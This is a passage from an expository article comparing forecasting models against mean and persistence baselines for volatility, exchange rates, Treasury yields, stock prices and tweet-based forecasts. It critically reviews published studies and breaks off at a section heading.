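These coefficients imply a long-run mean of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.0%, which would be the constant forecast. The persistence forecast would be 2.0%. Today's value also enters the weekly and monthly averages, so its total weight is about 0.47. Each of the four days before it gets about 0.07, each of the 17 days before those about 0.01, and the long-run mean gets 0.10. HAR therefore extends the mix of mean and last value described earlier by also giving weight to the previous 21 days.

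Kilic used HAR and several machine-learning models to forecast the S&P 500's volatility on a single day 1, 5 or 22 trading days ahead. The test ran from 2006 to 2025, and Kilic refitted every model once a year on all earlier data. Kilic didn't test a constant forecast, but its error would have been about 0.45, the squared standard deviation. This estimate is rough because the standard deviation covers 1996 to 2025 rather than just the test years. The models in the table use only past volatility as input. XGBoost is a widely used program for gradient boosting.

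| Days ahead | Constant (approximate MSE) | HAR | Feedforward network | XGBoost | HAR's R² against the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.102 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.167 | 0.164 | 0.183 | 0.63 |
| 22 | 0.45 | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.276 | 0.46 |

One day ahead, XGBoost has an R² of about 0.77 against the constant and −0.10 against HAR.

Kilic also estimated how much the forecasts were worth to an investor who adjusts a portfolio to keep its volatility steady. Under the study's assumptions, the investor would pay 4% of wealth for a perfect forecast. One-day HAR forecasts were worth 3.907%, and those from the five machine-learning models were worth between 3.902% and 3.906%. Using the average variance as a constant forecast in the same formula gives roughly 2.6%. This investor would therefore gain more than 1% of wealth by replacing the constant with HAR, but the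 choice between HAR and a neural network hardly matters.

HAR's three averages also work for implied volatility. *Assessing Volatility* (Viirret, 2025) forecast the next day's VIX during 2024 and found HAR and tree-based models the most accurate.

### Long horizons, missing inputs and small samples

The mean's disadvantage shrinks as the horizon grows and autocorrelation falls, as the horizon formula implies. In Kilic's data, HAR's R² against the constant falls from 0.79 to 0.46 within a month. Because volatility's autocorrelation fades slowly, the two forecasts may become nearly equal only at horizons many months longer.

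Crises make long-horizon forecasts look worse. For forecasts that Kilic dated to February–April 2020, HAR with a ten-year rolling window had a squared error of 0.865 one day ahead and 3.372 at 22 days. Past volatility helped little in predicting the pandemic crash a month in advance, but it was already informative one day after a jump. A constant would have missed the jump at both horizons.

A model can also end up near the mean because it lacks past volatility as an input. *Forecasting Stock Return Volatility Using Machine Learning Techniques and Macroeconomic Variables* (Maram, 2025) forecasts the S&P 500's monthly and quarterly volatility, then shuffles each input of two fitted models to measure how much accuracy they lose. Past volatility accounted for about two-thirds of the models' predictive power, followed by credit spreads, while measures of real economic activity contributed little.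 A model that forecasts the VIX from tweets alone has a similar disadvantage because it must infer from text what yesterday's VIX already shows.

Maram's results also illustrate the small-sample problem. The best models improved modestly on an autoregression, but the gains were not statistically significant. Forecasts got better with longer training windows and with monthly instead of quarterly data. Maram lists 14 financial and macroeconomic variables. By the $k/n$ rule, a least-squares regression on all 14, using 20 years of quarterly data, would need a true R² of about 17.5% to match the mean.

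HAR has three slopes, so with 250 days of data its threshold is only 1.2%, far below the R² values in the table. A short history of daily volatility is therefore unlikely to make HAR forecast as badly as the mean, but it can easily make a model with dozens of inputs do so.

### Noisy measurement of volatility

Nobody observes volatility directly. Before intraday data became common, researchers often scored variance forecasts against the squared daily return, and even good forecasts looked poor. Torben Andersen and Tim Bollerslev showed in 1998 that this was largely because the squared return is a noisy measure of variance.

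If the day's return is $r_t = \sigma_t z_t$, where $\sigma_t^2$ is the true variance and $z_t$ is an independent standard normal shock, then the squared return is $\sigma_t^2 z_t^2$. Its expected value is the true variance, but it is a very noisy measure of it. For example, when the true standard deviation is 2%, the variance is 4, but the squared return is below 1 on 38% of days.

Now suppose that a forecaster knows $\sigma_t^2$ exactly every day. Since $z_t^4$ averages 3, the forecast's mean squared error is $2E[\sigma_t^4]$. The variance of the squared return is this noise plus the variance of $\sigma_t^2$ itself. The perfect forecast's R² against the mean is therefore

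$$R^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(\sigma_t^2)}{2E[\sigma_t^4] + \text{Var}(\sigma_t^2)} = \frac{v}{2+3v}, \qquad v = \frac{\text{Var}(\sigma_t^2)}{(E[\sigma_t^2])^2}.$$

However much volatility varies, this R² stays below one third.

In the earlier market with calm and turbulent spells, suppose 0.5% and 2% are now the standard deviations of daily returns, and each kind of spell covers half of all days. The true variances are 0.25 and 4, which average 2.125, and $v$ is 0.78. A forecaster who knows the variance every day gets an R² of only 0.18. The other 82% of the variation comes from the shocks, which no forecaster could know.

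Intraday returns remove most of this noise. If the researcher adds up $n$ squared returns from within the day, each with the same variance, the perfect forecast's R² becomes

$$R^2 = \frac{v}{v + \frac{2}{n}(1+v)}.$$

Using all 78 five-minute returns in a full US trading day raises the R² in this example from 0.18 to 0.94. The gains are smaller in practice because volatility changes during the day and trading adds noise to prices.

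The way volatility is measured can even change whether the mean or persistence forecasts better. In this market, the autocorrelation of squared daily returns cannot exceed 0.18, because only 18% of their variation comes from the true variance. Yesterday's squared return therefore has at least 64% more squared error as a forecast than the mean. With five-minute data and spells that last for weeks, the autocorrelation is far above 0.5, and persistence forecasts much better than the mean. The weekly and monthly averages in HAR also help by reducing noise in the inputs.

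Measurement noise, like any noise in the outcome, makes real differences between models harder to detect and pushes every R² against the mean forecast towards zero, but it does not change which model is best on average.

### QLIKE and the choice of loss

Volatility researchers often report a second loss, QLIKE, alongside squared error. For a realised variance $h$ and a forecast $f$, Audrino and Chassot (2024), in *HARd to Beat*, define it as

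$$\text{QLIKE} = \frac{h}{f} - \ln\frac{h}{f} - 1.$$

QLIKE is zero for a perfect forecast and depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast. If the outcome is 4, a forecast of 2 has a loss of 0.31 and a forecast of 8 has a loss of 0.19. Squared error ranks them the other way round, with losses of 4 and 16. QLIKE penalises forecasts that are too low more heavily, which suits risk managers because underestimating risk is usually the worse mistake for them.

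The best constant under QLIKE is still the mean. The average loss depends on $f$ through $E[h]/f + \ln f$, which is smallest at $f = E[h]$. By the same argument at each date, the conditional mean is the best forecast under both losses. QLIKE is also robust to noisy measurement, because a noisy measure of variance that is right on average has the same conditional mean as the true variance.

Real models make mistakes, however, and the two losses weight them differently. Suppose the variance is 0.25 on a calm day and 4 on a turbulent one. Model A forecasts 0.5 and 4, so it is wrong only on the calm day. Model B forecasts 0.25 and 3, so it is wrong only on the turbulent day.

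| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Mean QLIKE | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Squared error strongly favours A because a miss of one point on the turbulent day outweighs everything else. QLIKE favours B because A's forecast for the calm day was twice the outcome.

In published tests, the choice of error measure can also change which model ranks higher. Audrino and Chassot estimated HAR by ordinary least squares and by weighted least squares, which gives some observations less influence on the fit. For each of 1,445 stocks, they found the set of models that a statistical test could not distinguish from the best one. Under squared error, that set included the ordinary version for 62% of stocks and the weighted version for 38%. Under QLIKE, the shares were 22% and 73%.

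Kilic's results also depend on the loss function when the models use only past volatility. One day ahead, none of the five machine-learning models had a lower squared error than HAR in the expanding-window test, but all five had a slightly lower QLIKE (0.580 to 0.583, against 0.586 for HAR). At 22 days, HAR did better than all five on both measures.

### A random forest that scored no better than the mean

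In one volatility study, a random forest did no better than the mean even though its inputs were clearly informative. Carr, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Predict Realized Variance*, forecast the S&P 500's variance over the next 30 days from option prices, using daily data from 1996 to 2016. For each day, they used 21 to 81 options with strike prices around that day's index level. Starting with the first 1,000 days as training data, they forecast 30 days at a time, refitting the models on earlier data and excluding training days whose outcomes overlapped with the test period.

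They tried two set-ups. In the first, the models forecast the variance directly. In the second, the models forecast the difference between the variance and a synthetic squared VIX built from the same options, and the researchers converted the result into a variance forecast. The table gives R² against the mean over all samples, which a forecaster could not have known in advance.

| Options | Synthetic VIX alone | Ridge, direct | Random forest, direct | Neural network, direct | Ridge, gap | Random forest, gap | Neural network, gap |
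|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.169 | 0.320 | −0.018 | 0.154 | 0.320 | 0.227 | 0.228 |
| 41 | 0.313 | 0.329 | −0.021 | 0.114 | 0.329 | 0.328 | 0.332 |
| 61 | 0.366 | 0.339 | −0.023 | 0.251 | 0.371 | 0.372 | 0.373 |
| 81 | 0.389 | 0.334 | −0.026 | 0.339 | 0.392 | 0.392 | 0.394 |

Ridge had an R² of 0.32 to 0.34 in the direct set-up, so the option prices contained plenty of signal that the forest failed to use. The forest's R² of about −0.02 does not prove that its forecasts were flat. Forecasting a constant training mean that was off by 0.14 standard deviations would give an R² of −0.02, but so would forecasts that had a correlation of 0.3 with the outcomes and varied slightly more than 0.6 times as much. The second case follows from the formula $R^2 = 2ar - a^2$, where $r$ is the correlation and $a$ is the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the outcomes.

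Changing the target raised the forest's R² to between 0.227 and 0.392, but most of that came from the synthetic VIX. With 81 options, the index alone scored 0.389, and the forest added only 0.003. The forest and the network also had nearly identical scores in every row of the gap set-up, and ridge's were very close from 41 options upwards.

One possible explanation is that these models mostly forecast a constant gap between implied and realized variance. Option prices usually imply more variance than later occurs, because buyers pay for protection, so subtracting the average excess improves the forecast. Comparing the models with a forecast that always uses the gap's training mean would show whether they learned more than this average, but the study does not include that comparison.

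The 60-day results are less uniform. The forest again scored about −0.02 in the direct set-up and between 0.24 and 0.34 in the gap set-up. The synthetic VIX's own score fell from 0.300 with 21 options to −0.155 with 81, so correcting it mattered much more.

Past returns and past variances hardly helped once the models had option prices. With 41 options, adding this history raised ridge's R² from 0.329 to 0.335 and the forest's from 0.328 to 0.332. Option traders already know the recent history of volatility, and their prices reflect it. The target was noisy, since Carr and colleagues computed it from daily returns. With 21 daily returns, sampling noise has a standard deviation of about 31% of the true variance, so even a perfect forecast would have had an R² well below 1.

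### Does machine learning beat HAR?

In recent studies, Kilic finds no systematic gain from machine learning over econometric models, and Audrino and Chassot find that HAR usually outperforms machine learning. But Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev (2022), in *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting*, find that machine learning outperforms HAR, especially at long horizons.

When the models use only past volatility, the results are closer than these conclusions suggest. The table shows the squared error of each model's one-day-ahead forecasts as a multiple of HAR's.

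| Model | Kilic, S&P 500 | Audrino and Chassot, 1,445 stocks | Christensen and colleagues, 29 stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | – | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Random forest | – | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Boosted trees | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| Feedforward networks | 1.00 | 1.32 | 0.95–0.99 |

Lasso and the tree-based models match HAR or do slightly worse. Only the neural networks of Christensen and colleagues beat it, by 1% to 5%. The same study tuned its ridge regression over a range of penalties wide enough to include a constant forecast. Ridge's error was almost the same as HAR's, so the constant evidently did not perform best on the validation data.

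Kilic's broader conclusion rests on two other models, whose results should be treated with caution. One is a HAR model whose coefficients switch between two hidden states. Its one-day error was 0.051, 45% below HAR's, which is a remarkably large gain for a model that uses the same past volatility. The other is ARFIMA, a model designed for slowly fading autocorrelation. Its error was about 0.104 at 1, 5 and 22 days, although forecast error normally grows with the horizon. In early 2020, its error was smaller at 22 days (0.783) than at one day (1.002).

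Kilic states that every forecast used only information available at the time. But an ARFIMA forecast that used data up to the day before the target would have the same error at every horizon. Until someone explains why the ARFIMA errors show this pattern, the comparison between HAR and machine learning is safer to rely on. In Kilic's tests on 40 US stocks from 2015 to 2025, machine learning likewise sometimes improved on HAR but did not systematically beat the best econometric model.

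#### Inputs and the form of the baseline

Machine learning's advantage grows when the models have more information. Christensen and colleagues added nine variables, including each stock's implied volatility, the VIX and an indicator for earnings announcements. The random forest's one-day error was then 10% lower than the basic HAR's, and the networks' errors were 6% to 12% lower. A least-squares HAR with the same extra variables improved by only 3%.

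Much of this gain disappears against a better linear model. When Christensen and colleagues took logarithms of the volatility variables in HAR, its error with the extra inputs was 10% lower, the same as the random forest's. The best network was less than 2% better. Audrino and Chassot use logarithms in all their models, so their HAR baseline already has this advantage.

Christensen and colleagues score forecasts of variance, Kilic scores forecasts of volatility, and Audrino and Chassot score forecasts of the logarithm of variance. When volatility is ten times its normal level, variance is a hundred times its normal level. A few extreme days can therefore dominate the squared errors in Christensen and colleagues' study but have much less influence on those in Audrino and Chassot's.

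Adding inputs does not always improve machine-learning forecasts. When Audrino and Chassot added the VIX, HAR's average squared error fell from 0.425 to 0.419, while the errors of lasso, the random forest, boosted trees and the network all rose slightly. In Kilic's study, adding financial and economic variables did not change the broad ranking much.

#### Horizon

Christensen and colleagues found the largest gains in one-month forecasts. With the extra variables, the random forest's error was 40% below that of the basic HAR and 31% below that of the logarithmic version. Adding the same variables to a HAR fitted by least squares produced an error 29% above that of the basic HAR. With past volatility alone, the forest was 2% worse than HAR and the best network was about 10% better, so the large gain required both the new variables and a flexible model.

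Kilic's results at the same horizon suggest the opposite, but Kilic forecasts volatility on the 22nd day alone, while Christensen and colleagues forecast average variance over the next 22 days. An average is easier to predict because daily surprises partly cancel out and the early days are close to the forecast date.

The 40% gain is also based on less data than it seems. The 847-day test period contains only about 38 non-overlapping 22-day periods. The 29 stocks provide less evidence than 29 independent tests would, because their volatility tends to rise and fall together.

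#### Refitting and training windows

Audrino and Chassot argue that earlier studies handicapped HAR by refitting it too rarely. In one study they criticise, the researchers refitted it only every 250 days. Audrino and Chassot refitted HAR every day on the latest 630 days, which takes about two seconds per stock for the whole test. They trained the machine-learning models once on data from 2016 to 2020, chose their settings on 2021 and tested them from January 2022. This put the machine-learning models at a disadvantage instead, because they were not refitted during the test.

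Refitting cannot explain the whole disagreement. Christensen and colleagues also trained their networks only once while updating HAR, and the networks still forecast more accurately. Kilic found that refitting every quarter instead of every year did not change the main rankings.

Audrino and Chassot report that HAR's forecasts get substantially worse when they refit the model every two days instead of daily. This is surprising, because one extra day should barely change coefficients estimated from 630 days. The forecasts may have worsened because the inputs were also updated only at each refit, which would make some forecasts look two days ahead instead of one. In that case, the test would measure the effect of a longer horizon rather than of old coefficients.

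The way researchers split the data can also favour machine learning. LeBaron found that kernel ridge regression reliably improved on HAR-type models for the Dow Jones index, but tested it on randomly chosen days. As with price levels, a random split can make a model look too accurate, because the monthly averages for two consecutive days share 21 of their 22 values. A chronological test would show how much of the improvement remains.

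#### Tuning and model size

Christensen and colleagues used small networks with 2 to 30 hidden neurons and mostly standard settings. They stopped training early and, in their better versions, averaged the forecasts of the best 10 of 100 networks. Averaging reduces the noise from each network's random starting weights. Networks with two or three hidden layers did best, and a fourth layer made the one-day forecasts worse.

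Audrino and Chassot gave their machine-learning models each stock's past 100 days of volatility and chose the settings separately for each stock, using one year of data. Fitting an unregularised regression with 100 inputs on about 1,250 training days would add roughly 8% to the noise variance, compared with 0.5% for HAR, which has three slopes and was fitted on 630 days. Lasso can remove most of those inputs, and its error was 2% above HAR's. The network's error was 32% above HAR's, perhaps because one year of validation data was too little to choose its settings well.

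Pretraining is another way to avoid learning everything from one series. *Foundation Time-Series AI Model for Realized Volatility Forecasting* (Goel, Pasricha and colleagues, 2025) tested TimesFM on 21 stock indices with data from 2000 to 2021. Without further training, TimesFM was only a reasonable baseline for forecasting the next day's variance. After being repeatedly updated on new volatility data, it forecast more accurately than HAR, ARFIMA and a third econometric model, and the improvement was statistically significant.

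## Back-tests on price levels, exchange rates and interest rates

Volatility tends to return to its average, so the training mean eventually becomes a reasonable forecast of it. For price levels, models struggle to beat a forecast that repeats the last value. The best-known evidence for this comes from exchange rates.

### Meese and Rogoff's test

By the early 1980s, economists had several models that fitted exchange rates reasonably well in-sample. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested three of them on the dollar's rates against the German mark, the yen and the pound, and on a trade-weighted average of dollar rates. Each model was a linear regression of the logarithm of the exchange rate on differences between the US and foreign economies in variables such as money supply, income and interest rates. The monthly data began in March 1973, at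 the start of the floating-rate period. For each month from November 1976 to June 1981, they re-estimated the models and forecast exchange rates 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead.

They also gave the models the actual future values of money supply, income and the other inputs, which no forecaster could have known. Even so, none of the main versions had a lower RMSE than persistence at any horizon, and neither did an autoregression or a larger system that forecast all the variables together. A few of the many variants did better than persistence, but usually only slightly, and for one currency at one horizon.

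The table gives RMSEs, roughly in per cent, for a variant in which price levels replace the monetary variables.

| Exchange rate | Persistence, 1 month | Three models, 1 month | Persistence, 12 months | Three models, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 3.17 | 3.31–3.78 | 12.98 | 15.25–17.52 |
| Dollar/yen | 3.70 | 3.70–4.42 | 18.31 | 20.55–21.80 |
| Dollar/pound | 2.56 | 2.57–2.94 | 9.96 | 12.28–14.77 |
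| Trade-weighted dollar | 1.99 | 2.18–2.48 | 8.65 | 9.45–10.48 |

Persistence forecast best, but its typical error for the yen a year ahead was still 18%. Its errors also grew faster than they would for a random walk with independent steps, where the 12-month error should be about $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$ times the one-month error. Here it was 3.9 to 4.9 times. Exchange rates may have had trends in these years that the models missed, or the difference could be chance, because the test period contains fewer than five separate 12-month periods.

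The drift forecast, which uses the mean return in the training data to capture a trend, was slightly better than persistence for the pound at 6 and 12 months, but much worse for the yen and the trade-weighted dollar. Under the earlier rule for choosing between zero and the historical average, estimating a drift from 45 months of data with a monthly standard deviation of 3.2% is justified only if the true drift is above about 0.5% a month, or 6% a year.

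Estimation error does not seem to be the main reason the economic models failed. In a companion chapter, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), Meese and Rogoff took the coefficients from economic theory and earlier studies instead of estimating them. They tried a wide range of values, but the models never beat persistence at horizons under 12 months, though some did at longer ones. Fixed coefficients helped Campbell and Thompson forecast stock returns, so their failure here suggests that the exchange-rate models were wrong.

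Later work has weakened the result but not overturned it. Using a new statistical test, *Was It Real?* (1985) found that the models did somewhat less badly in the early 1980s. *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think* (Engel, Mark and West, 2008) improved the forecasts by estimating the models on many countries at once and forecasting further ahead. *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think* (Engel and Wu, 2024) found that a standard model of the dollar fits much better now than it did in the 1970s and 1980s, and attributed the improvement to better monetary policy. But the evidence in the 2024 paper is a higher R² and stronger statistical significance within the sample, and the models of the 1970s also looked good in-sample.

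### Two versions of persistence

Many economists forecast the average exchange rate over a month, because it matters more for trade and inflation than the rate on any one day. A persistence forecast can then repeat either last month's average or the rate on the last day of that month. If daily rates follow a random walk, the last day's rate is the better forecast, because last month's average is about ten trading days out of date.

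The difference is large. Suppose that a month has $n$ trading days and that each daily step has variance $s^2$. The expected squared errors in forecasting next month's average are

$$\text{last day: } \frac{(n+1)(2n+1)}{6n}\,s^2, \qquad \text{last month's average: } \frac{2n^2+1}{3n}\,s^2.$$

With 21 trading days, these are $7.5s^2$ and $14.0s^2$. A forecaster who repeats the last daily rate would therefore have an R² of 0.46 relative to a forecast of last month's average, even though the daily rate is unpredictable.

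*Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. For ordinary exchange rates between two currencies, models that used daily or end-of-month data significantly beat last month's average in 74% to 80% of countries. The same forecasts significantly beat the last daily rate in only 3% or 4% of countries, about what chance would produce at the 5% level. All 18 earlier studies of average two-currency rates that the paper surveyed had used last month's average, the easier baseline.

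Persistence is less dominant for real effective exchange rates, which average a currency's exchange rates against its trading partners' currencies and adjust for inflation. Models that used daily or end-of-month data significantly beat the last daily value in 41% to 56% of countries.

Meese and Rogoff largely avoided the problem by using rates from a single day for the mark, the yen and the pound. They used monthly averages only for the trade-weighted dollar.

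### Machine learning and the Canadian dollar

Agyekum, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle*, repeated the comparison with machine learning. They forecast the monthly average number of Canadian dollars per US dollar from past values, rolling averages and the time of year. The test covered the 18 months from December 2024 to May 2026, and they refitted the machine-learning models each month on an expanding window. The baseline forecast for each month was the previous month's average.

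A positive Diebold–Mariano statistic is supposed to mean that a model had a lower squared error than persistence.

| Forecast | RMSE | R² against persistence | Reported Diebold–Mariano statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.0158 | 0 | – | – |
| Linear regression | 0.0197 | −0.55 | +3.06 | 0.007 |
| Random forest | 0.0202 | −0.63 | −2.49 | 0.023 |
| AdaBoost | 0.0225 | −1.03 | −2.42 | 0.027 |
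| Gradient boosting | 0.0228 | −1.08 | −1.80 | 0.090 |
| XGBoost | 0.0235 | −1.21 | −2.09 | 0.052 |

The study concludes that linear regression was the only model to beat persistence significantly, but by the errors it reports, no model beat persistence. The test statistic should have the same sign as the average of persistence's squared error minus the model's, which for linear regression is negative (0.0158² − 0.0197²). Either the statistic's sign is wrong, in which case linear regression was significantly worse than persistence, or the test used different forecasts from those in the table.

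This is a stronger result for persistence than it looks, because last month's average is the easier baseline to beat. If the daily rate is a random walk, changes in its monthly averages have an autocorrelation of about 0.25. A model could use that correlation to reach an R² of about 0.06 against last month's average, but none of these models did.

Linear regression can reproduce persistence exactly by giving the last value a weight of one and everything else a weight of zero. But it had to estimate these weights from fewer than 100 months of data, and about a dozen other inputs made this harder. The random forest was also limited because its forecasts are averages of past outcomes, so they cannot exceed the highest value in the training data. That value was about 1.406 at the start of the test, and the rate in the first test month was 1.424.

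The training mean would have done far worse than any of them. The study does not test it, but its annual averages imply an RMSE of about 0.08, five times that of persistence. Every model in the table would have an R² above 0.9 if the training mean were the baseline. The study also rates any forecast with an average percentage error below 10% as highly accurate. The training mean would meet that standard, with an average error of about 5%, because the exchange rate never moved far.

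### Treasury yields

*Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (Singh, Ogunfunmi and Das, 2026) tested the training mean as a forecast of US Treasury yields over the next 15 business days, using daily data from 1977 to January 2024. One version of the mean used the latest 1,044 business days, or about four years, and the other used all the data since 1977. The table gives average RMSEs in percentage points for bonds of three maturities. ARIMA is a family of linear time-series models, TimeGPT is a pretrained forecasting model and LightGBM is a gradient-boosting program.

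| Forecast | 1-year yield | 5-year yield | 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.136 | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| ARIMA | 0.135 | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| TimeGPT | 0.142 | 0.171 | 0.148 |
| LightGBM | 0.143 | 0.172 | 0.149 |
| Random forest | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.154 |
| Training mean, four years | 1.53 | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| Training mean, all data | 3.50 | 3.38 | 2.95 |

The four-year mean's error was 5 to 11 times that of persistence, which is consistent with the random-walk formula from earlier. With 1,044 days of training data and an average horizon of 8 days, the mean's squared error should be about (1,044/3 + 8)/8 = 44.5 times that of persistence, so its RMSE should be about 6.7 times as large. The mean of all the data had an even larger error, because yields fell over much of the period and the average still included the high rates of the early 1980s.

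For the one-year yield, the random forest had an R² of about 0.99 against the four-year mean and −0.16 against persistence. Persistence also usually did best at horizons of 20 and 60 business days. In the latest of nine time blocks, from 2021 on, the neural network PatchTST had slightly lower percentage errors than persistence for maturities of five years or more. With so many models, maturities and blocks, a few narrow wins over persistence are unsurprising.

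### An R² of 0.98 on closing prices

Most studies of price levels report R² against the test mean, and for a random walk this depends mainly on how long the test lasts. Over $n$ days, a random walk with step variance $s^2$ has an expected variance of about $ns^2/6$ around its own average. Persistence has an expected squared error of $s^2$ one day ahead, so its R² is typically about

$$1 - \frac{6}{n}.$$

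This gives 0.90 for a test of 60 days and 0.99 for one of 800 days, with no difference in skill.

Chen (2026), in *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction*, forecast the closing price of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, over 800 trading days ending in March 2024. The inputs were the opening and closing prices of the previous two days and the current day's opening price. The random forest had an R² of 0.984, XGBoost 0.980 and LightGBM 0.956.

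Chen does not report a persistence score for prices, but the other results allow a rough estimate. They imply an average closing price of about $420 and a standard deviation of about $33. If the typical daily move was between 1% and 1.2%, persistence would have had an RMSE of $4.2 to $5.0 and an R² of about 0.98. That is as good as XGBoost, close to the random forest, and much better than LightGBM, whose RMSE was $6.9.

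The directional accuracy of the forecasts confirms that R² is of little use here. LightGBM correctly predicted whether the price would close above or below the previous close on 52.8% of days, while always predicting a rise would have been right on 52.6%.

Some models did predict direction better. The random forest was right on 61.2% of days, and a logistic regression trained directly on direction was right on 71.1%. But both knew the opening price, which already contains the overnight part of the day's change. Suppose that overnight and daytime moves are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and that overnight moves account for a share $q$ of the variance. Predicting a rise whenever the market opens higher would then be right with probability

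$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{q}}{\pi}.$$

A share of 38% would be enough for 71% accuracy without any ability to predict what happens after the market opens. None of Chen's simple baselines use the opening price, so comparisons with them cannot rule this out. A forecast that repeats the opening price would be a fairer baseline for both the price and its direction.

### One bond index in three forms

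In *Deep Learning Forecasting of the U.S. Aggregate Bond Index*, Verma, General and Ndzonde Fonkou (2026) forecast the index one day ahead in three forms: a level, a log return and a fractionally differenced series, which lies between the two. They used 2,000 daily observations from March 2018 to February 2026 and tested a feedforward network on the last 20%. The persistence forecast repeats the previous value of whichever form the network is forecasting.

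| Form of the target | One-day autocorrelation | Network's mean absolute error | Persistence's mean absolute error | Network's R² against the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.998 | 0.216 | 0.213 | 0.987 |
| Log return | 0.027 | 0.00218 | 0.00310 | −0.0004 |
| Fractionally differenced | 0.860 | 0.231 | not reported | 0.57 |

On levels, the network and persistence practically tied, both with an R² of about 0.987. The formula above gives 0.985 for a random walk over 400 test days, which is enough to explain the high R².

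On log returns, the network's error was 30% lower than persistence's, but its R² against the mean was just below zero. Its forecasts were almost flat. As with the five stocks earlier, a constant forecast of zero should have an error about 29% lower than a forecast that repeats an old return, so the network's improvement over persistence required no skill.

The two results come from nearly the same forecast, because forecasting a return of zero is the same as using persistence on levels. The errors also match, since 0.213 points is about 0.22% of an index level near 98. Yet the forecast scores 0.987 against the mean on levels and about zero on returns.

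The harder baseline to beat therefore depends on whether the target is a level or a return. A level has an autocorrelation far above 0.5, so persistence is much harder to beat than the mean. For returns, the mean is the harder baseline. A researcher who compares a level forecast with the mean, or a return forecast with yesterday's return, can report a large improvement even if the model has learned nothing useful.

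A constant mean forecasts index levels badly, and a second network in the study did about as badly without information about the level. It read each 20-day window as an image, after rescaling the window to a fixed range. The rescaling removed the index level, so windows with the index near 85 and near 100 could produce the same image. The network's RMSE was 5.8 points, with an R² of −4.7. The study's summary statistics imply that the index averaged about 92 in the training data and 98 in the test data. Forecasting the training mean would have given an RMSE of about 6 and an R² of about −5.

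Verma and colleagues conclude that the feedforward network made its largest gains on the fractionally differenced series. This series subtracts a declining share of each past value from the current one:

$$\tilde{p}_t = p_t - 0.4\,p_{t-1} - 0.12\,p_{t-2} - 0.064\,p_{t-3} - \dots$$

The aim is to remove the wandering trend while keeping more information about the past than a simple daily change does. The comparison with the mean is misleading here too, even though an R² of 0.57 looks like a good compromise between 0.987 and zero.

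When the forecaster predicts $\tilde{p}_t$, every term on the right except $p_t$ is already known. Adding the known terms back turns the prediction into a forecast of the index level with the same error. The network's mean absolute error of 0.231 is therefore directly comparable with the 0.213 that persistence achieved on levels. The network's error was about 8% larger, although the two test periods differ slightly because the fractional series starts later. Using yesterday's index level as the forecast of $p_t$ would probably have predicted the fractionally differenced series better than the network did.

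## Forecasts from tweets, tested against meaningless text

The models of bond yields and index levels relied mostly on past prices. Many researchers now also give forecasting models news or social-media posts, which might add information that prices lack. Gueta and colleagues, who found that a constant nearly matched their best forecast of the federal funds rate, were testing this idea with tweets. Robert Shiller's "narrative economics" holds that popular stories move the economy by changing how people spend and invest. If so, tweets might help predict interest rates, volatility and share prices.

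### The tweets, the models and the baselines

The researchers collected two sets of tweets. The first has 2.4 million tweets from January 2007 to December 2020 on six topics, including business, politics and natural disasters. For each topic and date, they took the 200 tweets whose authors had the most followers and kept a random 100. The second has only 2,881 tweets, from September 2021 to July 2023. They needed these later tweets because they used GPT-3.5 to summarise them. Its training data ended in September 2021, so its summaries of earlier tweets might have reflected what happened next.

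The models forecast the funds rate, the VIX and the S&P 500, using the chronological 80/20 split mentioned earlier. Some received only past values of the target, some only text, and some both. If a model does better with both inputs than with past values alone, the text seems to help.

The text entered the models in three forms. The simplest was a daily sentiment score, averaged over that day's tweets. The second was embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text. The third was GPT-3.5's written analysis of a month of tweets and their possible effect on the market.

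The numerical baselines included the training mean, the last value and, for direction, always predicting a rise. There were also three text baselines:

- sentences made of random words
- real tweets in the wrong chronological order
- synthetic sentences with positive or negative cues that matched the target's next move

The first two are placebo inputs, which should contain no information about the target's next move. The third is a positive control that contains the answer, so a model that can use text should do well with it. *Lost in Prediction*, published in ICLR Blogposts, explains that these baselines were added during the project to check some intriguing results, which then looked much less promising.

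### The federal funds rate

The models forecast the next day's funds rate from the past week's sentiment scores, past rates or both. The table gives their mean squared errors. Using the training mean as the forecast gave an error of 15.66, and using the last value gave 28.71.

| Model | Past rates | Tweets | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 18.84 | 15.93 | 19.15 |
| Ridge | 18.84 | 15.90 | 19.12 |
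| Lasso | 18.14 | 15.66 | 18.14 |
| Support vector regression | 15.42 | 15.36 | 15.42 |
| Random forest | 37.08 | 24.63 | 37.58 |

The lasso that used only tweets had an error of 15.661, the same as the training mean's. This would happen if the penalty had set every coefficient to zero. Adding tweets to past rates left the errors of lasso and support vector regression unchanged and made the other three models slightly worse.

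Support vector regression on tweets had the lowest error, 2% below the mean forecast's. The tweets may not be the source of this small improvement, because a heavily regularised version of the model can forecast a constant other than the mean. If the training mean was at least 0.55 units from the test mean, about a seventh of a standard deviation, a better constant could account for the whole improvement.

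Linear regression on past rates did 20% worse than the mean, which is more than ordinary estimation error would explain. With about 1,766 training days, fitting a week of past values should add only about 0.4% to the error, and fitting a month should add about 1.7%. More likely, the relationship between past and future values changed after the training period, or a few extreme observations dominated the fit.

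#### What the models were probably forecasting

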